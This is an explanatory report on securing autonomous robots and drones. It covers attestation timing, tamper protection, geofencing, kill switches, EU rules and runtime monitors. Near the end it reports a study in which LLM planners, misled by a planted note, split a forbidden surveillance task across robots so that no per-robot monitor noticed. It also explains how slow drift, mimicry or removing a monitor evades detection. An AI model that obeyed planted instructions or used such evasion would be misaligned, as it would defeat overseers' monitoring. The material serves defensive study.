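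Old evidence is a bigger problem when a vehicle is moving quickly. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer can grant the request only if it has recent proof that its own software is intact. The prover here is the roadside computer, but the same reasoning would apply to a robot that had to prove its own integrity before crossing.

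Let L be the latency, the time between the request and the decision. Let A be the age of the evidence when the vehicle makes the request. If the vehicle is at distance d and travels at speed v, it will arrive after

D = d / v

The decision has to meet two time limits, and Nikou and colleagues define a margin for each:

response margin = D − L

freshness margin = F − (A + L)

F is the maximum age the policy allows for the evidence. The evidence's age at the moment of decision is A + L, because it continues to age while the computer processes it. A negative response margin means the decision comes too late to use, and a negative freshness margin means the evidence is too old.

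The researchers chose to set F equal to D, so the evidence may never be older than the time the vehicle has left when it makes its request. The freshness margin is then D − (A + L), and it is zero or more only if

d / v ≥ A + L

Multiplying both sides by v gives the minimum distance:

d = v × (L + A)

A vehicle at this distance also has enough time for the decision, because L can't be greater than L + A.

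Nikou and colleagues set L to 0.559 seconds, the time within which 95% of the decisions they measured were made. The table shows how far away the vehicle must be when it sends its request. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, the minimum is 30.6 × 0.559, or about 17 metres, if the evidence is brand new at that moment.

| Age of evidence at the request | Minimum distance at 50 km/h | Minimum distance at 110 km/h |
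|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7.8 m | 17.1 m |
| 1 second | 21.7 m | 47.6 m |
| 2 seconds | 35.5 m | 78.2 m |
| 10 seconds | 146.7 m | 322.6 m |

The verifier in the experiment renewed its evidence every two seconds and allowed gaps of up to ten seconds, so every row could occur with its existing settings. With the same latency, a delivery robot moving at 2.2 metres per second would need about 6 metres if the evidence were two seconds old and 23 metres if it were ten seconds old.

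The two larger distances depend heavily on the choice to set F equal to D, which the researchers acknowledge is a matter of policy. It isn't obvious why evidence about a roadside computer should expire sooner when the vehicle is nearer, since an intruder can do as much in two seconds whether the vehicle is 60 or 200 metres away. If the policy accepted anything up to five seconds old, two-second-old evidence would pass, and the vehicle would again need only 17 metres. Ten-second-old evidence would fail at any distance. An overseer should therefore use the formula to see how much distance a strict policy adds, and set the maximum age according to how quickly someone could alter the computer.

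Setting F equal to D also makes refusals harder to interpret. The system can label a refusal as an integrity failure, stale evidence or a late decision, and it checks for them in that order. When F equals D, a late decision always rests on stale evidence, so the system reports only the stale evidence. An engineer might respond by renewing the evidence more often, even though the problem was a slow network.

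The operator could instead request new evidence when the vehicle asks. If producing it took an extra second, the vehicle would need about 48 metres at 110 km/h. That is more than it would need if new evidence were ready, but less than if it used evidence that was already two seconds old.

The experiment combined a simulated vehicle and junction with real security hardware: a small onboard computer and a roadside computer with a TPM. Nikou and colleagues tried 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. When evidence was renewed every two seconds, 46 of them satisfied the policy, but only 24 did at the maximum interval of ten seconds. When every decision took five times as long and evidence was still renewed every two seconds, 27 satisfied it. An operator can change the renewal interval in a settings file, whereas making the network five times faster would be expensive.

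These figures come from one test platform that handled one vehicle at a time. The latency figure is based on 50 measurements with no competing network traffic. The researchers made only seven more under heavy network traffic, where the average rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds. Those seven are enough to show that network traffic slows the decision, but too few to estimate reliably by how much. The experiment sent messages over an ordinary network instead of a vehicle radio, and the researchers calculated the age of the evidence instead of measuring it. They also left out the time needed to change the lights and clear the junction, so a real ambulance would have to send its request from further away.

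### Who acts on the result

In the junction experiment, the same roadside computer ran the software that produced the evidence, the verifier that judged it, and the program that granted or refused the green light. The verifier detected a file that the researchers had modified. But Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who took over the whole computer could have suppressed that result, or ignored it and granted the request. A TPM can protect a signed measurement from forgery, but it can't make a compromised program act on it.

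The party that acts on the result must therefore be outside the attested machine. If a delivery robot's own driving software decides whether to stop after a failed attestation, altered software can keep driving. The robot doesn't control the operator's server, so the server can stop assigning it deliveries. The server can also withhold something the robot needs. For example, Birkholz and colleagues describe a maker that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device passes attestation.

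In the experiment, the vehicle's onboard computer sent a hash of its own software with each request, but it had no root of trust to provide independent evidence that the hash was accurate. Altered software could have sent the expected hash, so the check could catch an unregistered device but not a registered one that sent a false hash.

Refusing deliveries doesn't stop a robot that is already on the street, but a protected component inside the robot, separate from its main software, can. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that forces a device to restart unless the timer regularly receives new proof that the device is healthy, and the main software can't override it. A sudden restart would be dangerous on a road crossing, so a robot's watchdog would need a safe way to stop the robot first.

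Strict enforcement also lets an attacker cause trouble without altering any software. If a robot stops whenever its proof is late, someone who slows the network may be able to stop it. Nikou and colleagues suggest that the same kind of attack could deny the emergency vehicle its green light, though they didn't attempt one.

In a dissertation published by the University of Duisburg-Essen, Surminski notes that attestation doesn't prevent anyone from compromising a device, so its operator must eventually patch the flaw. Many critical devices can't stop to restart while they are working, so the dissertation presents a way to patch them as they run. A delivery robot can wait until it returns to the depot, if it still follows instructions to go there.

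The relying party can also be a member of the public. *Privadome* (Pillai, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for people who want to know whether a delivery drone has filmed them. A phone app cryptographically compares the person's position with the drones' positions and camera angles, without revealing the person's position to the regulator. With up to a thousand drones in a city, each query uses at most 6.59 megabytes of data.

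The person can then ask the drone for a signed audit trail showing which programs were allowed to receive its video, and use it to check that faces were blurred before other programs used the footage. The drone's root of trust attests its software, so the person doesn't have to trust the contractor flying it. The researchers note that India gave its higher grade of drone certification only to drones with suitable hardware. The scheme is a prototype and covers only registered drones, but it would let a neighbour check a claim that otherwise only the operator could check.

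### Attesting 10,000 robots

A verifier that took 0.56 seconds per robot and checked them one at a time would need about 93 minutes to attest the hypothetical fleet of 10,000. A few servers working in parallel could do it in minutes. An operator whose robots each have a mobile connection may therefore need only ordinary attestation, repeated for each robot.

Small drones or sensors in a swarm may have weaker connections and reach the verifier only through one another. Engineers have developed collective attestation for such groups, in which devices pass on or combine their neighbours' reports so that the verifier doesn't have to question each device separately.

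*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 of these protocols and finds that they differ in who judges the evidence. The judge may be a central verifier, neighbouring devices, a group that acts as a jury, or the device itself, if it has a root of trust that can compare the hashes correctly. Relying on neighbours avoids a single point of failure, but an overseer then has to consider what happens if an intruder captures several neighbours at once.

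The protocols also differ in how much they report. Some give a single yes or no for the whole group, and others list the result for each device. A single answer isn't much use for a large delivery fleet. If 1% of the 10,000 robots are out of signal, 100 will fail to reply, and some protocols treat a device that doesn't reply as compromised. With those protocols, the operator would get "no" every day. A list lets staff see which robots are missing and whether the same one repeatedly goes missing at the same hour.

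Other protocols check only a sample, which, as with witnesses, is better suited to finding a bad update than a single captured robot.

Ahmadi and colleagues found that nearly all the protocols they reviewed measure the program stored in memory, and only one follows the order in which instructions run. In *SeCA*, Wang, Sun and colleagues similarly criticize the collective schemes that guard against physical attacks, because these check the devices' unchanging code and miss a takeover of the running program. An operator may therefore have to choose between a shallow check of the stored code on every robot and a deeper check of the running program on a few. It could check the stored code across the whole fleet each morning and use something like ARI on the robots that seem to behave oddly.

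### What a valid attestation leaves open

A robot running the approved software can still act on false sensor input. If someone feeds its satellite receiver a false signal, the program will calculate a route from the wrong place. ARI can record inconsistencies that make such an attack easier to suspect, but Wang and colleagues say it can't confirm one. A related technique, proof of execution, can tie a sensor reading to the code that produced it. Earlier schemes required that code to run without interruption, which some devices can't allow. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) adapts the technique to those devices. Proof of execution makes it harder to invent a reading in software, but the sensor may still have received a false signal.

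The approved software may also be harmful. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the software Volkswagen had installed, so attestation against the company's own reference values would have succeeded in every car. It would also succeed if a robot maker sent out a hostile update and added its hash to the approved list. An outside overseer could keep a separate list and add a version only after examining it. Attestation would then show that the robots run the version the overseer examined, but the overseer would still have to find any problem during the examination.

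A learned model makes that examination much harder. The hash can show that a robot runs the same model that passed the operator's tests, but that model may have a hidden trigger that the tests never set off, or may be wrong about something. Attestation could have proved that every Waymo car had received the school bus update, but not that the update worked.

Some of the software that controls a robot may not be on the robot, as with the Eiliko toy. Even attesting the maker's servers might not have exposed Azdoufal's changes, because he altered the toy's memory and instructions, and a check of the programs alone would not cover those.

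Attestation also doesn't prevent or detect misuse by the owner, who can misuse the robot without altering its software. An owner whose robot is stalking someone on his orders could even show police the valid attestation result as evidence that nothing is wrong with the robot.

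## Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

Someone who wants a robot's altered software to pass attestation may have to open its case, because the keys that sign the evidence are inside. An owner can misuse the robot without opening the case, for example by ordering it to stalk someone.

A tamper-resistant part is hard to alter. Altering a tamper-evident part leaves a detectable trace. A tamper-responding part detects interference and acts on it, usually by erasing its keys.

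Suppose a thief opens a delivery robot overnight. If the case is only tamper-resistant, with glue and hardened screws, opening it takes two hours instead of ten minutes, but nobody may ever know if he closes it neatly. If it is only tamper-evident, he gets in within ten minutes but tears a numbered seal, which a depot worker notices in the morning. If it is tamper-responding, a switch under the lid makes a chip erase its keys. The robot then fails its next attestation, and the operator's server stops assigning it deliveries even if no worker has looked at it.

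A seal reveals tampering only if somebody checks its number against a record, because a thief may replace the broken seal with a new one. A tamper sensor needs its own battery to work while the robot is switched off. Neither device reveals tampering that happened before the maker fitted it. Shrestha and colleagues warn that parts altered during production or distribution may be hard to detect once a drone is on a mission.

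### Keys, start-up and updates

A secure chip internally creates a private key and signs messages with it. The robot's main computer can request a signature but never receives the key. An intruder who takes over the main computer can therefore get messages signed while controlling it, but can't copy the key.

Some chips don't store the key permanently. They use a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on microscopic differences between chips of the same design. When the power comes on, each cell in a block of memory settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern works as a fingerprint of that chip. If one chip's pattern varies by about 5% between power-ups, while the patterns of two chips differ by about 50%, the chip can correct the small variations and rebuild the same key. A thief who examines the chip with the power off finds no stored key, but the key exists on the chip while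 it is running.

Signed start-up, often called secure boot, blocks altered software, whereas attestation only reports it. Each program checks the maker's signature on the next one and starts it only if the signature is valid. The robot checks updates the same way.

The signature on an old version of the software stays valid after a new version is released. If version 12 fixes a flaw in version 11, an intruder could reinstall version 11, which the maker really did sign, and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the secure chip that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 12, the robot rejects version 11. The drawback is that the operator can't go back to version 11 if version 12 turns out to have a worse fault. The operator can wait a few days before raising the counter, but until then an intruder can still reinstall version 11.

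### The FIPS 140-3 levels

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3, sets four security levels, 1 to 4, for modules that hold keys. Independent laboratories test the modules, and US and Canadian federal agencies accept those that pass. The table draws on summaries of the physical requirements by the testing company atsec (2019) and in AMD's *Physical Security*.

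| Level | Physical protection | What it means for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | No special obstacle |
| 2 | Opaque cover, tamper evidence | He leaves a mark |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, numbered seals, tamper response on covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole enclosure, protection against induced faults | Breaking in from any side erases the keys |

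At Level 3, the laboratory must also test how the module responds to abnormal temperatures and voltages, unless the module has built-in protection against them. Level 4 requires that protection.

NIST describes the main goal as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and warns that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a particular module is secure. The rating covers only the module, so somebody could swap the camera next to a Level 4 chip even if the chip protects its keys well. An overseer who sees "FIPS 140-3 validated" in a robot's brochure should ask which part the maker submitted for testing and at which level it passed.

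### One key or 10,000

Suppose that extracting a key from a robot's chip costs $50,000 in labour and equipment. If all 10,000 robots in the imaginary fleet share that key, the thief pays $5 per robot. If every robot has its own key, he pays $50,000 for one robot and $500 million for the fleet. Separate keys therefore make the attack a poor investment without making the chip any stronger.

Separate keys also make recovery easier. An operator who learns that someone has opened one robot can cancel that robot's key and keep the rest working. With a shared key, the operator must either keep trusting a stolen key or replace it in 10,000 machines. Makers are tempted to share keys anyway, as Unitree did in the G1, because loading identical data into every robot is simpler than tracking a different key for each.

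The operator's server has to enforce the separation too. Shark's vacuums had individual certificates, but a certificate from one could command others.

Robots in a fleet can safely use the same public key to check updates, but theft of the maker's private key would endanger the whole fleet. The maker can reduce that risk by requiring several people to approve each signature.

### Why robots are a hard case

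The first version of NIST's standard, published in 1994, was meant for settings ranging from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". A bank can keep its key module under guard, but a delivery robot has to work in unprotected places. A thief can steal one, study it for months and buy another to practise on.

Physical protection is therefore best understood as a way to delay an attacker. If the operator notices within an hour that a robot is missing and cancels its keys, a chip that resists attack for a day protects the keys for long enough. The same chip protects a month of video stored on the robot much less well, because the video will still be worth stealing next year.

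In 2025 researchers defeated the physical protection of widely used trusted processors made by Intel and AMD. The companies replied that they don't claim their designs resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a computer in a guarded data centre, but the maker of a delivery robot can't assume that anyone will keep strangers away from its processor.

A stronger tamper response makes false alarms more disruptive. Delivery robots get kicked by pedestrians, bump down kerbs and stand in the frost, and any of these could set off a tamper sensor. If each robot has one false alarm every ten years on average, a fleet of 10,000 will have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Each one may erase a robot's keys and strand it until a technician arrives, so the operator will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

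Erasing keys can also destroy evidence. If the robot encrypts its log with a key that the chip erases, neither the thief nor the investigator can read the log. The robot can avoid this by encrypting the log so that only a private key held elsewhere can unlock it. The investigator can then still read the log after the chip erases everything it holds.

### A drone that detects tampering in flight

A robot on the pavement can usually stop when a tamper alarm goes off, but a drone in flight can't simply switch off its motors. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* that small drones that lose their command link may hover, fly home or land, depending on how they are configured. Designers face a similar choice about how a drone should respond to a tamper alarm.

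The right response to a tamper alarm depends partly on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose the sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 10,000, and someone has tampered with the drone on one flight in a million. A million flights will then produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 99% of alarms will be false. The drone's response therefore also has to be safe when nobody has tampered with it.

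Carrying on after a tamper alarm is the best response if the alarm is false, but the worst if it is real. Landing at once is safe over an empty field but may put the drone on a motorway. It also lets anyone who can set off the alarm capture the drone by waiting underneath. Flying home avoids that danger, but Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones rely on satellite positioning alone to find their way back. If the tampering affected the positioning system, the drone may go somewhere else. It could also carry a hostile device back to the depot.

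For a parcel drone, the best compromise is to land at the nearest site that the operator has already checked. If there is always one within a kilometre, a drone flying at 15 metres per second will need at most 67 seconds to reach it, compared with 11 minutes to fly home from 10 kilometres away. The drone should immediately erase keys it doesn't need for flying, such as those that unlock customers' addresses. It should keep the keys for its command link until it lands, so that the operator can divert it if, for example, children have started playing at the site.

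For a military drone over hostile territory, by contrast, exposing sensitive information may be worse than losing the aircraft. Shrestha and colleagues note that emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data, depending on the mission.

### No-fly zones

Makers also build in limits that apply even to a robot's rightful owner. Geofencing software compares a drone's position with a map and can keep it out of forbidden areas. The drone maker DJI introduced its system in 2013. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 it would reclassify the old no-fly zones as "enhanced warning zones" for most of its US drones. The app warns the pilot but no longer stops a flight over a nuclear plant, an airport or a wildfire, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

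DJI argues that the law makes the pilot responsible. It also says regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory but chose other tools, such as the identity signal that drones broadcast. Pilots with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review, which could delay rescue crews. DJI's map of the airspace around airports also didn't always match the FAA's.

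These are better reasons to fix the system than to stop enforcing it. DJI could have unlocked zones automatically for pilots with official approval. The company's claim that geofencing was always "educational" is hard to reconcile with the licence pilots needed to enter some zones. DJI also reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gave no figures.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether all pilots can be relied on to follow the rules, and cited a recent collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones in the US, so the removal can't have caused it, and the old system hadn't prevented it. The collision does support the critics' view that some pilots will fly where they shouldn't, and a barrier can stop careless pilots even if determined ones get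 round it.

Determined pilots have several ways around a drone's geofence, which depends on satellite positioning that somebody can fake and a stored map that an intruder could alter. Tamper protection can make the map harder to alter, but it can't stop the maker from removing the limit. DJI removed its geofence through an ordinary update, and any airport that relied on it lost that protection.

### Remote disabling

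A kill switch lets someone disable a machine from a distance, which can make theft pointless. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. When some of it reached Chechnya, the thieves found that it had been locked remotely.

The same power makes a kill switch a target. Anyone able to send the command could halt all 10,000 delivery robots at once, some of them in the middle of a crossing. San Francisco's blackout showed how much disruption a few hundred stopped cars can cause even when nobody intends it.

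The designer also has to decide what happens when no message arrives. If the robot stops only when it receives a command, a captor can keep it running by blocking the signal. If it instead needs a fresh signed permit every hour, blocking the signal will eventually stop it. But, as with strict attestation, a jammer can also stop robots that nobody has captured, and a long server failure will stop the whole fleet. Permits suit a slow delivery robot better than a drone, because the delivery robot can pull over safely.

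An operator can limit the damage from a misused stop command by having it tell robots to find a safe place and stop, instead of cutting their power. It can also limit each command to 100 robots, but if each batch needed a separate one-minute approval, stopping a fleet of 10,000 would take 100 minutes. That is too long if a bad update is sending robots into traffic. A better rule would let one person stop a few robots and require two people to stop the whole fleet.

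### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires some tamper protection from 20 January 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus moved other deadlines in July 2026 but not this one, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms.

Under the section on "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Makers must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to critical software needs similar protection. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to that software or its configuration.

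Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* stresses that records of tampering should include legitimate interventions too. A record of break-ins alone would miss a hostile update with a valid signature.

A separate section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It also requires a log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software, covering five years after each upload. The log may be used only to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so this provision gives a neighbour injured by a robot no right to see it.

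The regulation does not define "adequately." According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the standard EN 50742 sets out one way to comply. Because the machine collects the evidence itself, a copy should be stored elsewhere, as with any robot's log.

The rules appear to cover delivery robots, and Heute's *Mähroboter* uses robot lawnmowers as its example. They exclude weapons, aircraft, machines designed for the military or police, and motor vehicles covered by the EU's approval law. They also exclude many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums. Machines on the market before the deadline can stay in use and on sale. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission must bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

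### Repair

Sealing a robot's case hinders repair as well as tampering, because replacing a broken wheel and installing a spying device both require opening the robot. Makers argue that sealing keeps thieves out and stops amateurs from damaging the brakes. Owners reply that it also forces them to pay the maker's prices and leaves them unable to fix the robot if the maker goes out of business.

The owners' suspicion has some support. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress that it had found little evidence for makers' reasons for restricting repairs, though it mainly studied products such as phones and cars. Since July 2026, an EU directive has barred makers of certain goods from using hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate and objective reason. The directive covers washing machines and phones but not delivery robots.

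The European Union's machinery rules require repair access as well as protection. Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment, and technicians must be able to remove and replace frequently changed components easily and safely.

Makers can keep a robot both tamper-resistant and repairable by sealing less of it. The wheels, battery and lid can sit outside the sealed part, while the secure chip stays inside a small module that a technician replaces whole. Brakes and cameras are harder, because an owner may need to replace them and a bad replacement could hurt someone. For those parts, tamper evidence is better than a lock. The robot could record the new part and run a safety test, and the operator's server could assign it no deliveries until it passed.

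This helps owners only if independent repairers can complete the process. If only the maker can register a new camera or issue keys for a replacement module, an owner may be free to open the robot but unable to get it working again. A regulator could require makers to let accredited repairers do both, with each repairer signing the work with its own key. A dishonest repairer could still install a bad part, but the signature would identify who did it.

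## Detecting a takeover from the robot's behaviour

A dishonest repairer could fit a delivery robot with a camera that works normally during the robot's safety test and supplies false pictures later. Software attestation would still succeed, because nobody has changed the software. But the robot would start moving in ways that its orders don't explain, and an overseer can look for such movements without relying on attestation.

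### Predicting the next movement

A robot obeys the laws of physics whoever controls it. If an engineer knows a drone's weight and how fast its motors are turning, she can calculate how far it should tilt in the next tenth of a second. A monitor can repeat this calculation throughout a flight and compare each result with the sensors. Engineers call the difference the residual:

r_k = y_k − ŷ_k

Here y_k is the sensor reading at step k, and ŷ_k is the reading the monitor predicted from the commands. Wind and sensor noise cause small residuals even without a takeover, so the monitor averages the squared residuals over a short window and raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold.

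Suppose a delivery robot is instructed to drive straight ahead at 2 metres per second, and the threshold is 0.5 m². Someone starts interfering with its satellite positioning in the third second.

| Second | Predicted distance | Reported distance | Residual | Average squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 2.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.01 m² |
| 2 | 4.0 m | 3.8 m | −0.2 m | 0.025 m² |
| 3 | 6.0 m | 7.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.35 m² |
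| 4 | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.825 m² |

The alarm goes off in the fourth second. Without averaging, it would have gone off a second earlier, but any single bad reading would also have triggered a false alarm.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, introduced a version of this method for drones and rovers. They called the expected relationship between commands and motion a "control invariant" and wrote it as two equations:

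x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

The state x includes the vehicle's angle and speed, u is the command, x′ is the next state, and y is what the sensors should read. The researchers ran each vehicle on 20 missions and chose the values of A, B, C and D that best fitted the recordings. A model fitted to one vehicle predicted another vehicle's behaviour poorly, and even changing the control software on the same drone made its model fit poorly.

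Choi and colleagues tested the monitor on eleven combinations of vehicle and software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. They imitated attacks by altering sensor readings, motor signals or control settings during 20 missions for each combination. The monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. It took 0.6 seconds to detect false satellite positions on a rover. A changed control setting on a drone took 1.1 seconds to detect because the drone lost its balance only gradually.

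None of the 220 normal missions, 20 for each combination, produced a false alarm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% of missions if the missions were independent. At that rate, the imaginary fleet would have about 2,800 false alarms in its 200,000 deliveries a day.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, cites lower detection rates of 35–75% for standard residual detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate. The rates fall further when the attacker knows part of the robot's model. Choi and colleagues assumed that attackers knew neither how the control program worked internally nor the planned route, which probably made the attacks easier to detect.

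Engineers can choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a common method that scales each residual by its normal variation. For one sensor, the quantity to test is

w = r² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms on 5% of checks, and a threshold of 15.1 gives them on 0.01%. The residual needed to set off the alarm only doubles, from about 2σ to 3.9σ, while false alarms become 500 times rarer. Real robots rarely do this well, because potholes and gusts cause far more large residuals than a bell curve predicts.

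### Slow deviations

Residual detectors respond well to sudden jumps but can miss a slow drift until it has grown large, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains.

Suppose the false signal shifts the delivery robot's reported position by 10 centimetres a second, and the monitor's window lasts five seconds. The residuals grow from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, and the average of their squares is 0.11 m², well below the threshold. The monitor then clears its total and starts predicting again from the robot's reported position, which is already half a metre off. After ten minutes the reported position is 60 metres off, and the monitor has not raised an alarm.

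Choi and colleagues' monitor also restarts from the vehicle's reported state, because small errors would otherwise pile up and cause false alarms. But if an attacker falsifies that state, the monitor's predictions gradually shift to match the false data. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) measured a similar effect in simulation. When a monitor made its predictions only from trusted data, its predicted range contained the right answer at least 99.1% of the time. That fell to 52.6% in the hardest test when the monitor fed attacked readings back into its predictions.

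A monitor that examines a longer record can do better. Park and Yoo (2026, *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*) simulated false satellite-navigation positions that drifted at 2 to 20 centimetres a second. The autopilot's built-in check never triggered, but a separate monitor that analysed each drone's residuals afterwards detected the drift in all 20 runs at each speed tested. It also wrongly flagged one of ten normal runs, but ten runs are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate with any confidence.

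An attacker can always push the robot off course more slowly, but it then takes longer to reach anywhere useful to him. At 2 centimetres a second, pushing a drone 100 metres off course takes 83 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly. A pavement robot is more vulnerable, because moving it two metres may put it in the road, and at that speed this takes only 100 seconds.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory mimic the vehicle's normal behaviour closely enough to avoid detection. They suggest that the vehicle could regularly switch to a different set of control settings and make a few test manoeuvres. An attacker who didn't know the new settings would probably supply sensor readings that didn't match. This resembles an overseer's random challenge to a live video feed, except that the vehicle tests its own sensors.

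A physics check has two larger gaps. It compares a robot's motion with its commands, so it can't detect a captor who logs in with a stolen password and sends ordinary commands. A captor who took over the vehicle's control program could also remove the monitor, which Choi and colleagues put inside that program. The monitor is safer on a separate computer that receives the sensor data directly.

### Written rules and fallback controllers

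A runtime monitor can also check whether the robot is following written rules. For a delivery robot, one rule might be that the lid opens only within 10 metres of an address with a current order. Checking this rule could catch even a thief who uses a valid login.

An alarm based on a written rule shows an investigator which rule was broken and which events broke it. A learned detector can detect patterns that nobody thought to forbid, but its alarms are harder to interpret. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, trained a neural network to examine a drone's commands and sensor readings in sequence. It ran on a home-built drone's computer and could block a suspicious command before the flight controller received it. They report 98% accuracy against four kinds of attack. Because that figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, an operator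 can't use it to work out how often a false alarm would make a healthy drone abandon a delivery.

Detectors based on written rules also need tuning. Shrestha and colleagues describe an earlier one whose designers had to adjust it to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

Checking a rule about location requires accurate position data. If a drone's satellite receiver places it outside a no-fly zone when it is inside, a simple monitor will miss the intrusion. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* describes a monitor that uses data that might be false but allows for possible falsification, because ignoring such data would discard useful information. With one check a second, this monitor detected 99.84% of intrusions, compared with 90.43% for a version that used only trusted data.

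The robot's complicated main software drives most of the time. A monitor switches control to a fallback controller when it predicts that the robot is about to break a safety rule. The fallback is a simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly and that can do little except keep the robot safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) traces such designs from an early one called Simplex to SOTER, a framework for robots.

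The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. A delivery robot moving at 2.2 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 2.2² / (2 × 1.5), or about 1.6 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks five times a second, the robot may travel another 0.4 metres before the switch. A rule against rolling off the kerb therefore has to take effect about two metres from the edge.

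Braking is a poor fallback for some robots. A four-legged robot may fall over if it stops in mid-stride, so *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* argues that the recovery controller must account for which feet are on the ground. A fallback controller also prevents only the harms that its rules describe, so a captor who drives the robot carefully and films through windows would never trigger it.

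### A violation that no single robot commits

Kekatos and colleagues mainly studied groups of robots that break a rule together. They simulated a surveillance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. A language model planned each robot's tasks, and an ordinary controller moved the robot. The orders forbade the robots to assemble a complete profile of a protected site without approval.

During the mission, the robots found a misleading note that an adversary had planted in their information. The planners treated it as guidance and divided the forbidden task among the four robots. One robot collected the site's coordinates, another took pictures, and the other two recorded the site's communications equipment and access routes. Each robot was allowed to do its own part.

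The group committed three violations: it assembled the profile, it exceeded its limit on total radio transmissions, and one drone entered a sensitive zone without prior authorisation from the command side. The monitors on the individual robots detected none of these, but a monitor that combined all four robots' reports detected all three and correctly identified the robots involved.

In a related test, the researchers varied how many robots shared the transmission of 1,200 bytes. Each robot was allowed to send up to 500 bytes, and the group up to 900 in total. With two robots, each sent 600 bytes and broke its own limit. With three or more, every robot stayed within its own limit, and the violation was visible only in the group's total.

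Kekatos and colleagues then tested what happened when reports went missing.

| Monitor | All reports arrive | One report lost | One robot jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | Finds 0 of 3 | Finds 0 of 3 | Finds 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary group monitor | Finds 3 of 3 | Finds 2, wrongly clears 1 | Finds 1, wrongly clears 2 |
| Group monitor that tracks missing reports | Finds 3 of 3 | Finds 2, marks 1 "unknown" | Finds 1, marks 2 "unknown" |

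The more careful group monitor worked because the system numbered every report, so a lost one left a gap, and because a clock away from the robots kept running when one of them stopped reporting. An "unknown" gives a commander a reason to look again, even though it doesn't identify the violation, whereas a false all-clear discourages a second look.

The commander also has to decide how long a silence must last before it triggers a warning. Waiting two seconds gave about 2.9 false warnings per mission, because radio links sometimes stall for harmless reasons. Waiting ten seconds gave none, but real jamming then took about nine seconds to detect. The researchers considered five seconds the best compromise, with one false warning every two missions and detection in about four seconds.

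These results show that group monitoring can work, but not how often it would work in the field. The researchers planted violations that their rules already described, and caution against treating the perfect scores as operational accuracy. A patient adversary could spread the collection across several missions, and people can't write rules against objectives they haven't anticipated.

Someone who took over ten of a delivery company's robots could film a house for ten minutes by having each robot pause outside it for one minute. Each pause would look like ordinary waiting, so only a monitor that adds up the whole fleet's stops could notice the filming.

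### Watching from outside the robot

Stuxnet, malicious software found in 2010, altered the commands to industrial machines while replaying normal sensor readings to their operators. A monitor that received only those readings would have found little difference between them and the values it expected, so it would have raised no alarm. Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) recount this case in *ViSTR-GP* to explain why they checked a robot arm with an overhead camera that the arm's controller couldn't influence.

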